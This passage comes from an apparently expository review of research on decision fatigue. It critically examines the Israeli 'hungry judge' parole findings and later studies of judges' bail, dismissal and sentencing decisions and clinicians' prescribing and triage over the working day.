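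The result depends heavily on the spread of case lengths, and the recorded standard deviations were about 5 minutes, not 2. Glöckner also ran the simulation with a skewed distribution, in which most cases are short and a few are very long, and reported similar results. But his parameters for that version imply a much gentler fall, as the last column of this table shows.

| Minutes left | Approvals that fit | Refusals that fit | Approvals among cases started | The same, with skewed case lengths |
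|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 36% | 34% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% | 34% | 32% |
| 5 | 12% | 46% | 13% | 28% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% | 6% | 26% |

With the skewed lengths, some approvals are very quick, so the share of approvals never drops below about 25%, however little time is left. Planning of this kind would then lower the approval rate before a break by around ten points, which leaves most of the original fall unexplained.

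The artificial decline also depends on the simulated judge knowing something about the next case. Danziger and colleagues maintained that the real judges did not, although a remark from a clerk might have been enough. Glöckner therefore simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops once a case has run past the time limit, and the decline disappeared. A drop of about 15% returned when Glöckner removed the last 5% of rulings from each session and made neighbouring rulings weakly correlated. The final case of a session is the one that runs over, so it is more often an approval, and deleting final cases disproportionately removes approvals.

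It is unclear whether Danziger and colleagues trimmed their data in this way. Their description could also mean that they left the highest case numbers off the graph, which would not change the remaining points. Either way, trimming cannot be the main cause of the decline, because later researchers found a steep decline in the full set of 1,112 rulings.

Glöckner also acknowledged that the simulated sessions opened with about 45% approvals, compared with 65% in the real ones, and that the first session of the day opened high even though a board was unlikely to have carried a long case over from the day before. Glöckner estimated that planning could account for a drop of between 15% and 45%, so it may explain part of the curve, but the simulation does not show that any Israeli judge planned this way.

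### Did granting parole tire the judges?

Glöckner could not obtain the original data, but Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta later did. Their 2019 paper, *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, updated an analysis they first circulated in 2017. They assumed for the sake of argument that case order was random, and tested whether the rulings fitted Danziger and colleagues' explanation.

If granting parole takes more mental effort than refusing it, a judge who has granted more requests by a given point in a session should be more depleted, and so less likely to grant the next one. Daljord and colleagues found the opposite. In their model, each earlier grant in a session multiplied the odds of approval by 1.43, while each later position in the session multiplied them by 0.66.

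If a judge's first case has a 60% chance of approval, the odds are 1.5. After five refusals in a row, the odds for the sixth case are 1.5 × 0.66⁵, or a chance of about 16%. After five grants, the two influences nearly cancel and the chance is still about 53%. In this model, approvals fall steeply only in sessions where the judge has been refusing parole.

Differences between judges could create this pattern even if earlier grants had no influence. A judge whose approval rate falls slowly over a session will have granted more requests by the tenth case than a judge whose rate falls fast, and will also be more likely to grant the tenth. Daljord and colleagues therefore let the rate of decline and the response to earlier grants vary by judge. The average influence of earlier grants on the log-odds fell from 0.36 to 0.17. The estimate was positive for five of the eight judges, clearly so for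 two. It was negative for the other three, as the theory predicts, but one of these estimates was almost zero and the other two were imprecise.

Only one judge fitted all three of the theory's predictions: a decline within sessions, a recovery after breaks, and fewer approvals after earlier grants. Two judges showed no clear decline or recovery. Danziger and colleagues' original article suggested a stronger pattern, reporting that every judge approved more requests at the start of a session than at the end. Both claims about individual judges are shaky because there were so few rulings per judge.

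The results count against the idea that granting parole in particular tires judges. As Daljord and colleagues acknowledge, they do not rule out that judges tire from hearing cases, whatever the ruling. Another possible explanation, which fits what the court staff said, is that similar cases arrived together. If a board heard a group of strong cases from one prison or one lawyer, each approval would be a sign that the next case was strong too. Adjusting for the recorded characteristics left the decline unchanged, but these did not include whether the prisoner had a lawyer.

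Some versions of ego depletion theory hold that people save effort for later. If so, a judge who knows a break is coming has less reason to save effort, and approvals should rise in the last case or two before the break. Daljord and colleagues saw small rises at the end of the first and third sessions, but these came from only a few cases.

### New data from the same setting

*Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025) uses newly collected Israeli parole files from 2005, 2006 and 2008. It is not an independent replication, because two of its four researchers, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim, also co-wrote the original study. The researchers mainly wanted to learn whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison. To do that, they first had to establish that a case's position in the hearing order affected the ruling.

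They began with 2,360 cases and nine judges. They removed 779 postponed cases, 91 in which the lawyer and the prosecution had agreed on the outcome beforehand, and 454 that were not new parole requests. Further exclusions, mostly for missing or inconsistent records and very long prison sentences, left 804 rulings from 82 days.

Approvals fell again, but much less. The raw rate dropped from about 60% at the start of a session to around 30% at the highest positions. After adjustment, each later position lowered the chance of parole by 1.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 0.75 to 2.0), so a prisoner heard eighth would have a chance about ten points lower than one heard first. At that rate, a 30-point fall would take about 22 positions, but the median case was only fourth or fifth. Shuffling the positions at random 500 times produced no comparable pattern, so the decline is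 unlikely to be due to chance.

The 2011 study counted postponements as refusals, which probably explains some of the difference between its result and the new one. In the new data, judges postponed more cases as a session went on. A similar trend in the 2011 data would have made the approval rate fall more steeply.

Leaving postponements out creates a different problem, because the approval rate can then fall without any more refusals. Suppose that of 100 cases early in a session, a judge approves 40, refuses 30 and postpones 30. Of 100 similar cases late in the session, she postpones ten that she would have approved earlier, so she approves 30, refuses 30 and postpones 40. Among the cases she decides, approvals drop from 57% to 50%. Meier and colleagues repeated their analysis with postponements counted as "no parole" and got similar estimates for the effect of release. They did not know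 how the postponed cases ended, and some may not have been parole requests.

### Lawyers and long cases again

The new data partly support Weinshall-Margel and Shapard. Of the twelve characteristics that Meier and colleagues checked, only legal representation clearly varied with a case's position in the session. Prisoners among the first three cases were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those heard later, and prisoners with a lawyer were 18 points more likely to get parole. Lawyers could therefore account for about three points (0.17 × 18) of the gap in approvals between the first three cases and the rest.

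Meier and colleagues adjusted for this in several ways. Their main model, which produced the figure of 1.38 points, already allows prisoners with and without lawyers to differ in every other respect. They also weighted cases so that early and late groups had lawyers equally often, and accounted for how many cases each lawyer handled. Neither step changed their conclusions. Adjusting for the prison of origin made little difference either, so hearing one prison's cases together does not seem to explain the decline.

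Glöckner's explanation fit this data poorly. If judges put off long cases until after a break, cases at the start of a session should take longer than those at the end. Meier and colleagues found no such difference. Each later position in a session changed the length of a case by 0.04 minutes, with a standard error of 0.16. Dropping the last five minutes of every session left the decline about the same size. Dropping the first three or the last three cases made it smaller but did not remove it.

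These checks are more convincing than the short 2011 reply, but some doubt remains about how the cases were ordered. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service set the order at random, though it was sometimes disrupted when vans or lawyers got stuck in traffic. The original article said the lawyers' arrival determined the order. The staff whom Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed said boards worked through one prison at a time and left prisoners without lawyers until last. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and none describes a documented lottery.

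### Who went back to prison

Prisoners heard later in a session were also more likely to return to prison by 2013, with each further place raising the chance by about 0.9 to 1.1 percentage points. Meier and colleagues conclude that early release reduces reoffending, perhaps because prisoners learn more about crime while inside or because prison conditions are harmful.

The estimate of parole's effect on reoffending treats a prisoner's place in the hearing order as a kind of lottery. Moving 100 prisoners one place later means 1.38 fewer releases and 0.89 more returns to prison. If place affects reoffending only by changing who gets parole, dividing 0.89 by 1.38 gives about 64 fewer returns for every 100 extra releases. This estimate applies only to borderline prisoners, whose release depended on when the judge heard their case.

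That is a very large effect for a group in which 42% returned to prison overall. A direct comparison, adjusted for the prisoners' records, found that those released early were only 12 points less likely to return. Meier and colleagues suggest that borderline prisoners may benefit more than others from early release. The larger estimate is also imprecise. Its confidence interval runs from about 13 points to more than 100, and a drop of more than 100 points is impossible. For comparison, they cite Di Tella and Schargrodsky's 2013 study in Argentina, which found that electronic tagging instead of prison reduced reoffending by 11 to 16 points.

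The same figures would arise if prisoners heard late were already more likely to reoffend. Judges would then have had good reason to refuse more of them, and the refusals would not have caused these prisoners' higher rate of return. Meier and colleagues answer that adjusting for recorded characteristics barely changed their results. By their calculation, unrecorded differences would have to be more than three times as important as the recorded ones to account for the whole decline in approvals. The calculation assumes that the recorded differences are a good guide to the unrecorded ones. The researchers had no data on pending charges, which judges must consider by law, and no hearing transcripts.

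The original study had no measure of whether rulings were right. Return to prison is an imperfect one, since the ruling may itself change what a prisoner does later, and a return therefore does not prove that a refusal was right. It does have an advantage over the equivalent measure in bail cases, because nearly all these prisoners got out eventually and the researchers could follow those refused parole as well as those released. Comparing prisoners released early in a session with those released late would be more informative. If judges had only become stricter, a smaller share of the late group should reoffend, but that difference should shrink or disappear if they had also become worse at telling good risks from bad ones.

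### How much of the finding survives

Approvals probably did fall over a session in these Israeli hearings. The decline appears in two sets of files, and in the second it persists after adjusting for lawyers, prisons and case length. Chatziathanasiou concluded in 2022 that there is no "hungry judge" effect on the evidence discussed. That was too strong as a verdict on the decline itself, because showing that something else could have produced the pattern doesn't establish that it did, and the newer data count against the most ingenious alternative.

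The fall from 65% to almost nothing should no longer be used to estimate how a long session affects a judge. A better estimate is 1.4 points per place, though it may partly reflect unrecorded differences between early and late cases. It also still needs support from researchers who weren't involved in the original study.

Neither study contains evidence that hunger was the cause. Neither shows that an upcoming break mattered, since both counted cases from the previous break. If judges tire, their fatigue depends on how much they have done since they last rested, not on how soon the next break is. The upcoming break matters only in Glöckner's explanation, where it leads the judge to put off long cases.

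It is also unknown whether the late rulings were worse than the early ones. If the order of cases really was arbitrary, some prisoners who stayed in prison would have gone free if the judge had heard them earlier, and one of the two possible rulings for each of them was wrong. The files do not show whether judges were too strict late in a session or too lenient at the start.

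## Do judges in other courts decide differently as the day goes on?

If long sessions make judges refuse more requests, the decline in approvals seen in Israel should appear in other courts too. This is hard to check because most American courts don't record when each hearing starts. The largest study outside Israel covers bail decisions in an American city, and smaller ones cover traffic charges in Arkansas and bail in New Jersey. Researchers have also looked for effects of fasting and lost sleep on judges.

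### Bail hearings in an American city

Shroff and Vamvourellis analysed the decisions of 41 judges who each handled at least 500 arraignments between 2010 and 2015. The judges released 58% of defendants without conditions and set bail for most of the rest. Defendants given bail usually went to jail, because only about 7% of them could pay it at the hearing.

One judge sits from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with lunch from 1 to 2.15. A second judge sits from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., with dinner from about 9.15 to 10.15. The court must by law hear defendants within 24 hours of arrest. It generally hears them in order of arrest, and staff said that they don't schedule cases by the likely decision.

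Raw release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points at the start of the day shift and by almost 10 points between 5 and 6.30 p.m. To see how much of these drops came from case mix, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated what the release rate would have been if every case in a session had been heard at the same time of day. They combined a model that predicted the time of a hearing from the characteristics of the case with one that predicted release from the time and those characteristics. With enough data, the combined estimate is accurate if either model is correct, provided that the records include everything relevant.

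After this adjustment, the rate fell only about 6 points before lunch and about the same amount between 6 p.m. and dinner. Much of the steep early drop therefore came from the mix of cases. The exact share is unclear, because the raw and adjusted figures cover different hours and too few hearings took place at the very start of a session to give precise adjusted rates. Adjusting for further details, such as defendants' jobs and education, hardly changed the results.

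The remaining 6 points do not look much like fatigue. Release rates stayed flat from lunch to the end of the day shift, and from dinner to 1 a.m. The rate rose by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −2 to 3) from the half hour before lunch to the half hour after it. If tiredness had caused the morning's decline and lunch had cured it, the rise should have been about 6 points. Dinner made no clear difference, though some judges seem to have worked through it.

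The decline appeared in the first session of a shift, whether the shift began in the morning or at 5 p.m. Time awake doesn't explain this well either, since a decline caused by it should have continued after the meal. Perhaps judges start leniently and then become stricter, or perhaps the first defendants of a shift differ in some way that nobody recorded.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as the day went on, since agreeing might be the easy option. They used 39,157 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which the prosecutor's request was known. Prosecutors asked for bail in 76% of cases, and judges set it in 57% of those. When prosecutors asked for release, judges agreed 99% of the time. The overall rate of agreement stayed flat through every session and did not change significantly over lunch.

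Stricter judging alone does not easily explain this. The judges almost never refused a release that the prosecutor wanted, so if prosecutors' requests had stayed the same, a 6-point drop in releases should have raised agreement by about 6 points. Both results could hold if prosecutors asked for bail more often as the session went on, perhaps because later cases were more serious in some unrecorded way or because the prosecutors were getting tired themselves.

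### Traffic charges in Arkansas

Hemrajani and Hobert (2024), in *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, did find a decline over a session. They collected the traffic cases closed in 2019 and 2020 in Pulaski County, the most populous in Arkansas. Most drivers paid their tickets, but about 16,500 charges came to a hearing. Nearly all the hearings were arraignments, at which the driver enters a plea and the judge may dismiss the charge. In a session the researchers watched, the typical arraignment took about a minute, and one judge told them forty an hour was possible.

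At arraignments, the chance of dismissal fell by about 3 percentage points with each hour of a session. For a speeding charge, the predicted chance fell from around 30% at the start to under 18% at the end. Confirming the charge is the easy option because judges generally accept a police officer's evidence at this stage. When a ticket lists several charges, a judge may drop a minor one, such as not wearing a seat belt, but might not bother when tired.

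At trials, the time since the start of the session made no difference. Hemrajani and Hobert had expected this, because a trial takes an hour or two and more is at stake. A driver whose charge survives the arraignment can still contest it at trial, where losing means punishment. The result fits the view that people put in more effort when it matters more. It also fits the idea that the number of decisions matters, since a judge makes far fewer in an hour of trials. Fines did not rise late in a session, although the researchers had expected tired judges to default to the maximum.

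Clerks call cases in the order they processed them, and court staff said the charges don't affect this order. But if drivers who arrive early go first, they may also be better prepared, for example by bringing proof of insurance.

Dismissals became more common again after lunch, as expected if rest helps. But across all hearings, the dismissal rate was 28% just after lunch, compared with 20% at the start of the morning. Rest might restore the morning's rate but shouldn't raise it far above that, so the afternoon cases probably differed from the morning ones.

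Hemrajani and Hobert add that judges may have informal quotas. A judge who feels that about a fifth of charges deserve dismissal could use up that allowance early and become stricter without being tired. The study also counted every dismissal, whatever the reason, so some of the change may have come from prosecutors.

### Two judges in New Jersey

Court records seldom show how a judge behaves during a hearing. *Tired Judges?* (Torres and Williams, 2022) used observations of 284 bail hearings in two New Jersey courts and measured fatigue by the order of cases and the length of the session. One judge engaged less with defendants as fatigue increased, and fatigue was related to the amount of bail for both judges. According to Shroff and Vamvourellis, the study found no evidence that fatigue affected how often judges departed from prosecutors' recommendations.

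Two judges, two measures of fatigue and three outcomes give twelve relationships to test. If none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95¹²). The finding on bail amounts is less likely to be chance because it appeared for both judges, but two judges are too few to show how judges in general behave. The result for engagement suggests that fatigue could change how a judge treats a defendant even when the ruling stays the same.

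### Judges who fast

Researchers could not use the Israeli meal breaks to separate the effects of hunger from those of tiredness. Ramadan provides another way to study hunger in judges, because observant Muslims eat and drink nothing between dawn and sunset during the month. Mehmood, Seror and Chen (2023), in *Ramadan Fasting Increases Judicial Leniency in Judges from Pakistan and India*, report a sample of roughly half a million cases and 10,000 judges, with Pakistani cases going back to 1950 and Indian cases to 1997.

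The researchers compared longer fasts with shorter ones, not different times of day. Ramadan follows a lunar calendar and moves through the seasons, so the fast is longer in some years than in others. Its length also depends on latitude and can differ by up to two hours between districts on the same day. Courts assign cases to judges at random, subject to workload, so Muslim and non-Muslim judges in the same court should receive similar cases.

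Each extra hour of fasting raised Muslim judges' acquittal rate by about 4 percentage points in Pakistan (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 8.3) and about 7 percentage points in India (−0.5 to 14). This counts against the simplest explanation of the Israeli findings, that hunger alone makes judges harsher. If it did, longer fasts should have led to fewer acquittals.

The Ramadan study measures the combined effect of hunger and religious observance, so it doesn't show that hunger makes judges lenient. Ramadan also calls for prayer, reflection and self-restraint, and a judge who is fasting may be thinking about mercy. Hunger could make judges harsher while the religious meaning of the fast has a stronger effect in the other direction. Comparing Muslim with non-Muslim judges does not separate the two effects, because the non-Muslim judges neither fast nor observe the ritual. A better comparison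 would be with judges who observe Ramadan but cannot fast for medical reasons, or who go without food for reasons unrelated to religion.

The evidence that Muslim judges responded to the fast is weaker than the large sample suggests. They decided only about 24,000 of the cases in the main analysis. Non-Muslim judges' acquittal rates also rose with the length of the fast, by about 1 percentage point an hour in Pakistan and 3 in India, though neither increase was statistically significant. The increase for Muslim judges was only about 3 points an hour larger in each country. If the estimates are independent, the standard error of that difference is also 3 to 4 points, so chance could easily explain it.

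Another analysis in the paper makes the result harder to interpret. Mehmood and colleagues compared Muslim and non-Muslim judges in India directly, once for Muslim litigants and once for non-Muslim ones. In both comparisons, the effect of an extra hour of fasting on acquittal rates differed between the two groups of judges by no more than about half a point. The researchers take this as a sign that fasting does not make Muslim judges harsher towards non-Muslims, but it also seems to make an effect of several points specific to Muslim judges unlikely. A simpler comparison gives the main finding more support: Muslim judges in India acquitted about 20 points more often during Ramadan than in other months, and non-Muslim judges showed no such change.

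The study also has some evidence on the quality of the decisions. Higher courts in India overturned about 22% of the verdicts that reached them on appeal. Each extra hour of fasting lowered this figure by about 1 percentage point for Muslim judges compared with others. The defendants these judges acquitted were also no more likely to appear in a new criminal case.

A reversal shows only that a higher court disagreed. Reversals might also have become rarer because the mix of appeals changed, for instance if higher courts overturn acquittals less often than convictions. Mehmood and colleagues adjusted for which cases were appealed and found a slightly larger drop in reversals, of about 2 points. These results do not suggest that longer fasts made the verdicts worse, but they do not rule it out.

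### The Monday after the clocks change

When clocks go forward in spring, the night from Saturday to Sunday is an hour shorter. In *Sleepy Punishers Are Harsh Punishers*, Cho, Barnes and Guanara (2017) used this to study how lost sleep affects American federal judges. They reported that sentences between 1992 and 2003 were about 5% longer on the Monday after the change than on the Mondays a week earlier and a week later. That would add three months to a five-year sentence.

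Holger Spamann, a legal scholar at Harvard, reanalysed the data in *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?* (2018). He explains that the published result came from a different statistical model from the one Cho and colleagues described in their article. The described model was better suited to the question, and it gave no significant effect. There was also no significant effect without the control variables, as Cho and colleagues had acknowledged in a note.

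Spamann also objected that the length of a prison sentence is only one part of harshness. A judge first decides whether to send someone to prison. Suppose that on an ordinary Monday judges send 90 people to prison, 85 of them for 60 months and five for 6 months. The average sentence is 57 months. If judges on a sleepy Monday keep those five people out of prison and treat everyone else the same, the average rises by about 5%, to 60 months, even though the judges have been more lenient.

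Something similar may have happened in the real data. In an earlier version of the critique, Spamann (2017) reported the opposite result for the second measure of harshness. When the analysis accounted for the decision whether to imprison, the estimated effect on sentences became much smaller and was no longer significant.

New data are an even better test, because nobody could have chosen the original model to fit them. Spamann did not find the effect in federal sentences from 2004 to 2016, and sentences on the Mondays after the clocks went forward were on average slightly shorter. The claim that sleepy judges punish more harshly should therefore not be used as evidence. Sleeping for only four hours might still change a judge's decisions, but a study of one lost hour could easily miss that.

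### How large the changes are

The table compares the results that can be expressed in percentage points. It includes the Israeli parole boards for scale.

| Court | Decision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole boards, original files | Parole granted | About −60 points over a session, unadjusted |
| Israeli parole boards, newer files | Parole granted | About −10 points from the first case to the eighth |
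| American city, before lunch or dinner | Release without bail | About −6 points over roughly three hours |
| American city, after lunch or dinner | Release without bail | No clear change |
| Arkansas traffic court, arraignments | Charge dismissed | About −3 points an hour, or −12 over a session |
| Arkansas traffic court, trials | Charge dismissed | No clear change |
| Pakistan, Muslim judges | Acquittal | About +4 points per extra hour of daily fasting |
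| India, Muslim judges | Acquittal | About +7 points per extra hour of daily fasting |

Apart from the original Israeli result, the declines over a session range from 0 to about 12 percentage points. A drop of the same number of points is proportionally larger when the starting rate is lower. In Arkansas, the fall from 30% to 18% cut dismissals by two-fifths, while the 6-point fall in the bail court cut releases by only about a tenth.

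The declines also don't seem to depend only on how many decisions a judge has made. At forty arraignments an hour, a fall of 3 points an hour is less than a tenth of a point per case. In the newer Israeli parole files, the fall was 1.4 points per case. Parole hearings are longer and probably harder, so each one might tire a judge more. But differences in how each court orders its cases could also explain the gap.

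Shroff and Vamvourellis still think decision fatigue is real, because they doubt that all the studies reporting it in other fields are wrong. But if many of those studies share a weakness, such as unrecorded changes in case mix, their number is less reassuring. Apart from the newer Israeli files, no large court study of time of day seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. A 2026 review by Choudhury and Saravanan nevertheless reports that people in every field make better decisions in the first half of the day. Its evidence includes a study of two judges, but the court studies can't show that earlier decisions are better.

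In the bail court, a defendant's chances of release depended more on the judge than on the time of day. If judges' release rates there follow a normal curve, two judges picked at random will differ by about 11 percentage points on average for identical cases. In Arkansas, Hemrajani and Hobert found no significant differences between judges, so the time of the hearing may have mattered more than the judge there.

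## Do clinicians prescribe, test and refer differently late in a session?

The study of Israeli parole boards soon prompted similar research in medicine. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Doctors more likely to prescribe antibiotics later in the day* (2014) reports that it led Jeffrey Linder, a doctor at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, to wonder whether time of day also affects doctors' decisions. This is easy to investigate because electronic records show when each visit took place and what the doctor ordered. But patients have some choice over when they come, so those seen late may differ from those seen early. For example, someone who wakes up with a fever may take the last free appointment of the day, while someone due for a check-up may have booked the first one weeks ago.

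### Antibiotics for coughs and colds

In *Time of day and the decision to prescribe antibiotics* (2014), Linder and colleagues analysed 21,867 visits by adults with acute respiratory infections over 17 months. Most of these infections are viral, and antibiotics do not work against viruses. The odds of an antibiotic prescription were 1% higher in the second hour of a clinic session than in the first, 14% higher in the third and 26% higher in the fourth, after adjustment for the patient, the diagnosis and the doctor. According to HealthDay's *Docs more likely to prescribe unneeded antibiotics later in day* (2014), about five more patients in every hundred were prescribed antibiotics at the end of a session than at the start.

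Linder thought the demands of a clinic wore doctors down. He also suspected that patients' expectations contributed, since a tired doctor may find it easier to write a prescription than to explain why the patient doesn't need one. The records could not show what patients asked for, how ill they were, how tired the doctor was or whether the clinic was running late.

Linder's team also analysed 31,838 visits to 561 clinicians, according to a summary in Patient Care Online. For diagnoses that can justify an antibiotic, the prescribing rate was 78.8% in the last hour of a session and 76.4% in the rest of the session. For diagnoses that cannot, the rates were 50.6% and 47.6%.

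If we treat prescriptions in the first group as hits and those in the second as false alarms, signal detection theory gives a sensitivity of 0.78 both before and during the last hour, while the criterion moves from −0.33 to −0.41. On this reading, the doctors became slightly more willing to prescribe but no worse at telling the two groups apart. Antibiotics went to more patients who might benefit and to more who would not. The diagnosis is a poor reference standard, though, because the prescribing doctor records it and may pick one that supports a decision already made.

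### Opioids and cancer screening

*Association of Primary Care Clinic Appointment Time With Opioid Prescribing* (Neprash and Barnett, 2019) covers 678,319 American appointments for a new painful condition, all with patients who had not received an opioid in the past year. Doctors prescribed an opioid at 4.0% of their first three appointments of the day and at 5.3% of their 19th to 21st, a relative increase of a third. The comparison was within each doctor's own schedule, so differences between doctors with short and long lists cannot explain the increase.

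Prescriptions for anti-inflammatory painkillers and referrals to physical therapy showed no similar pattern. This makes it less likely that patients seen later needed more treatment of every kind, although they could still have been in worse pain.

Doctors also prescribed opioids more often when they fell behind, at 5.2% of appointments that started at least an hour late compared with 4.4% of those that started less than ten minutes late. Running late gives even a rested doctor a reason to choose the quickest treatment. Delays tend to build up over a session, so researchers who look only at the order of appointments can mistake time pressure for fatigue.

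The same problem affects a study of cancer screening by Hsiang and colleagues (2019). According to the medical website Figure 1, doctors ordered breast cancer screening for 63.7% of eligible patients seen at 8 a.m. The rate dropped to 48.7% during the morning, rose at noon and was 47.8% at 5 p.m. This change is much larger than those for antibiotics or opioids, and almost all of it happened within a few hours. The screening rate is also closer to a measure of quality, because all the patients were eligible for the test. But a doctor who is running late can reasonably leave a routine mammogram for the next visit. Linder, commenting on the study, said he had a "3 o'clock fade" himself but that the underlying problem was too much work for the time available.

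Doctors also differ in how their decisions change over the day. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* (Trinh, Hoover and Sonnenberg, 2021) compared the first and last hours of the day for 20 American doctors, most of them in specialist clinics or general internal medicine. Sixteen ordered fewer tests per patient in the last hour, as the researchers had predicted. The difference was statistically significant for only four doctors, one of whom ordered more tests in the last hour, about 22 per patient compared with 15 in the first. The average fall across all 20 doctors was about 0.2 tests per patient, but would have been about 0.5 without that doctor.

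### Five kinds of drug in Australia

*Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) used records from Australian general practitioners (GPs) to test a prediction that some prescriptions would rise and others fall. This is a harder test of a theory than predicting a change in one direction. The researchers reasoned that antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (drugs for anxiety and insomnia) are easy to prescribe, because patients often want them and a refusal takes explaining. Statins, which lower cholesterol, and osteoporosis drugs take more effort, because the GP has to think of them during a visit about something else, check earlier test results and persuade a patient who may feel no benefit.

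The main sample contained 262,456 consultations with 2,909 GPs from 2013 to 2016, and the researchers repeated the analysis on 234,219 consultations from 2000 to 2003. They measured fatigue by a consultation's position in the GP's list for the whole day, which doesn't separate time on task from time of day. The table shows the change in the odds of a prescription over 15 consultations, an average day's work. The figures for the older records are converted from the published change per consultation.

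| Drug | Prescribed at | Prediction | Change, 2013–16 | Change, 2000–03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics | 12.1% of consultations | Rise | +9% | +6% |
| Opioids | 5.3% | Rise | No clear change | No clear change |
| Benzodiazepines | 2.9% | Rise | −6% | No clear change |
| Statins | 3.6% | Fall | −21% | −30% |
| Osteoporosis drugs | 1.2% | Fall | −25% | −15% |

Three of the five predictions held, in both periods. The absolute changes are small. At these prescribing rates, antibiotic prescriptions rise by about one per hundred consultations over a day's work, and statin prescriptions fall by about seven per thousand. The raw antibiotic rate rises more sharply, from 10% at the first consultation to 16.6% at the fortieth, but only GPs with very long lists see a fortieth patient, and they may prescribe more at any hour. In the adjusted model, the rate rises from 10% to only about 12%.

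Maier and colleagues suggest that strict Australian rules on opioids and benzodiazepines may have made prescribing them the exception, so it was no longer the easy choice. The explanation is plausible, but they offered it after the predictions had failed.

Case mix could explain the three successes. The researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and several other characteristics, but they had no record of whether a patient had booked ahead or come in that day. In a hypothetical example, half of the early patients have a new illness and half have come for a review. GPs give antibiotics to 16% of the first group and 8% of the second, and statins to 0.5% and 6.5%, so the overall rates are 12% for antibiotics and 3.5% for statins. If new illnesses make up 60% of visits later in the day, the rates become 12.8% and 2.9%. These changes are close to the observed ones, even though the GPs treat each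 group the same way all day. Linder's study is less open to this objection because it compared only patients with respiratory infections.

The timing doesn't fit fatigue very well either. In Australia, the largest change in antibiotic prescribing came between the first five patients of the day and the next five. In Boston, there was almost no change until the third hour of a session.

### Two million army consultations

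The largest of these studies, *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,012,297 Israeli army consultations with 317 doctors between 2015 and 2019. It included only days on which a doctor saw at least 20 patients. The table gives the share of consultations that ended in each decision, by hour, with each hour labelled by its start time.

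| Decision | 8 a.m. | Noon | 1 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referral | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Sick leave | 12.4% | 10.9% | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Exemption from some duties | 7.8% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| Antibiotics for a respiratory infection | 9.7% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |
| Spinal X-ray for low back pain | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The result for antibiotics conflicts with Linder's. The prescribing rate stayed level until noon and was slightly lower in the afternoon. If the odds had risen by 26% over the morning, as they did over a session in Boston, the rate would have gone from 9.7% to about 12%. The X-ray rate showed no consistent trend either. Gutman and colleagues chose these two decisions because earlier research suggested they were sensitive to fatigue.

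The other three decisions did change, and the researchers attribute this to decision fatigue. However, they had no data on how ill the soldiers were. Even without fatigue, sick leave could be less common in the afternoon, because soldiers who wake up ill have good reason to see a doctor straight away, and leave granted at 4 p.m. spares a soldier little of that day's work.

Emergency referrals and duty exemptions partly returned to their morning levels after lunch, which looks more like the effect of a rest. But the noon figures come from what the researchers presumed was the lunch break, when clinics saw fewer patients. Patients seen during lunch may have more urgent problems, which would raise referrals at noon and make the drop at one o'clock look like a recovery.

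Civilian doctors employed by the army granted sick leave more often than military doctors (12.2% against 9.4%), but the two groups showed similar trends over the day. Gutman and colleagues take this as a sign that both are susceptible to fatigue. The trends would also be similar if the mix of patients changed over the day in the same way for both groups.

### The Swedish nurses

Andersson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems in their study of nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line. They had reason to expect an effect, because an earlier study by members of the same team had found that surgeons scheduled about 40% of their first patients in a half-day session for an operation, but only about 20% of their last. They designed the nurse study to detect an effect half that size, or 0.2 standard deviations.

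The dataset contained 231,076 calls and 174 nurses, but the main tests used only a small part of it. One test compared calls taken during the overlap between the morning and afternoon shifts (9,648 calls, 143 nurses). The other compared calls taken just before and just after a break (3,794 calls, 75 nurses). It included only nurses who took at least five calls in quick succession on each side of the break.

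The researchers first explored older calls from the same service to find fair comparisons. The journal then accepted their registered plan, which set the strength of evidence they would require. The plan kept them from choosing a measure of fatigue or a predicted direction of effect after seeing the results. Because the journal had already agreed to publish, a null result was no less likely to appear than a positive one.

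Nurses took calls from a shared queue, so nobody could save the simple calls for tired nurses. Preregistration alone would not have controlled for case mix. The comparison around breaks used calls from slightly different times of day, but they were close enough together that the mix of callers should hardly have changed.

The team predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their own most common rating for a given complaint and would rate calls as more urgent. During the overlap, the odds of choosing the usual rating were 7% higher among nurses near the end of their shift (95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher), and their urgency ratings were 0.05 standard deviations higher. Contrary to both predictions, the odds of choosing the usual rating were 9% lower before a break than after it, and urgency ratings were 0.04 standard deviations lower, although neither difference was clear.

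Andersson and colleagues report that in every test the data were at least 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. This overstates the evidence. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows for. The team allowed for effects with a standard deviation of 10, although the urgency scale runs only from 0 to 4. Most of those effects were impossibly large, so a small real effect would have counted as evidence of no effect. In a rough recalculation that allows for effects of around 0.2 standard deviations, the overlap result for urgency is about neutral, but the two comparisons around breaks still favour no increase by at least ten to one.

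For urgency during the overlap, the interval ran from almost exactly zero to 0.10 standard deviations, which is about a seventh of a step on the five-step scale. On this evidence, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is very unlikely, but one of 0.05 is possible.

A Scottish study of similar work, *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (Allan, Johnston and colleagues, 2019), did find a change across about 4,000 calls to 150 nurses on a national helpline. The nurses' decisions became more cautious as the time since their last break increased, but were not significantly related to the time or number of calls since the start of the shift. Hours at work made little difference in either the Scottish or the Swedish study, so their results conflict only on the effect of breaks.

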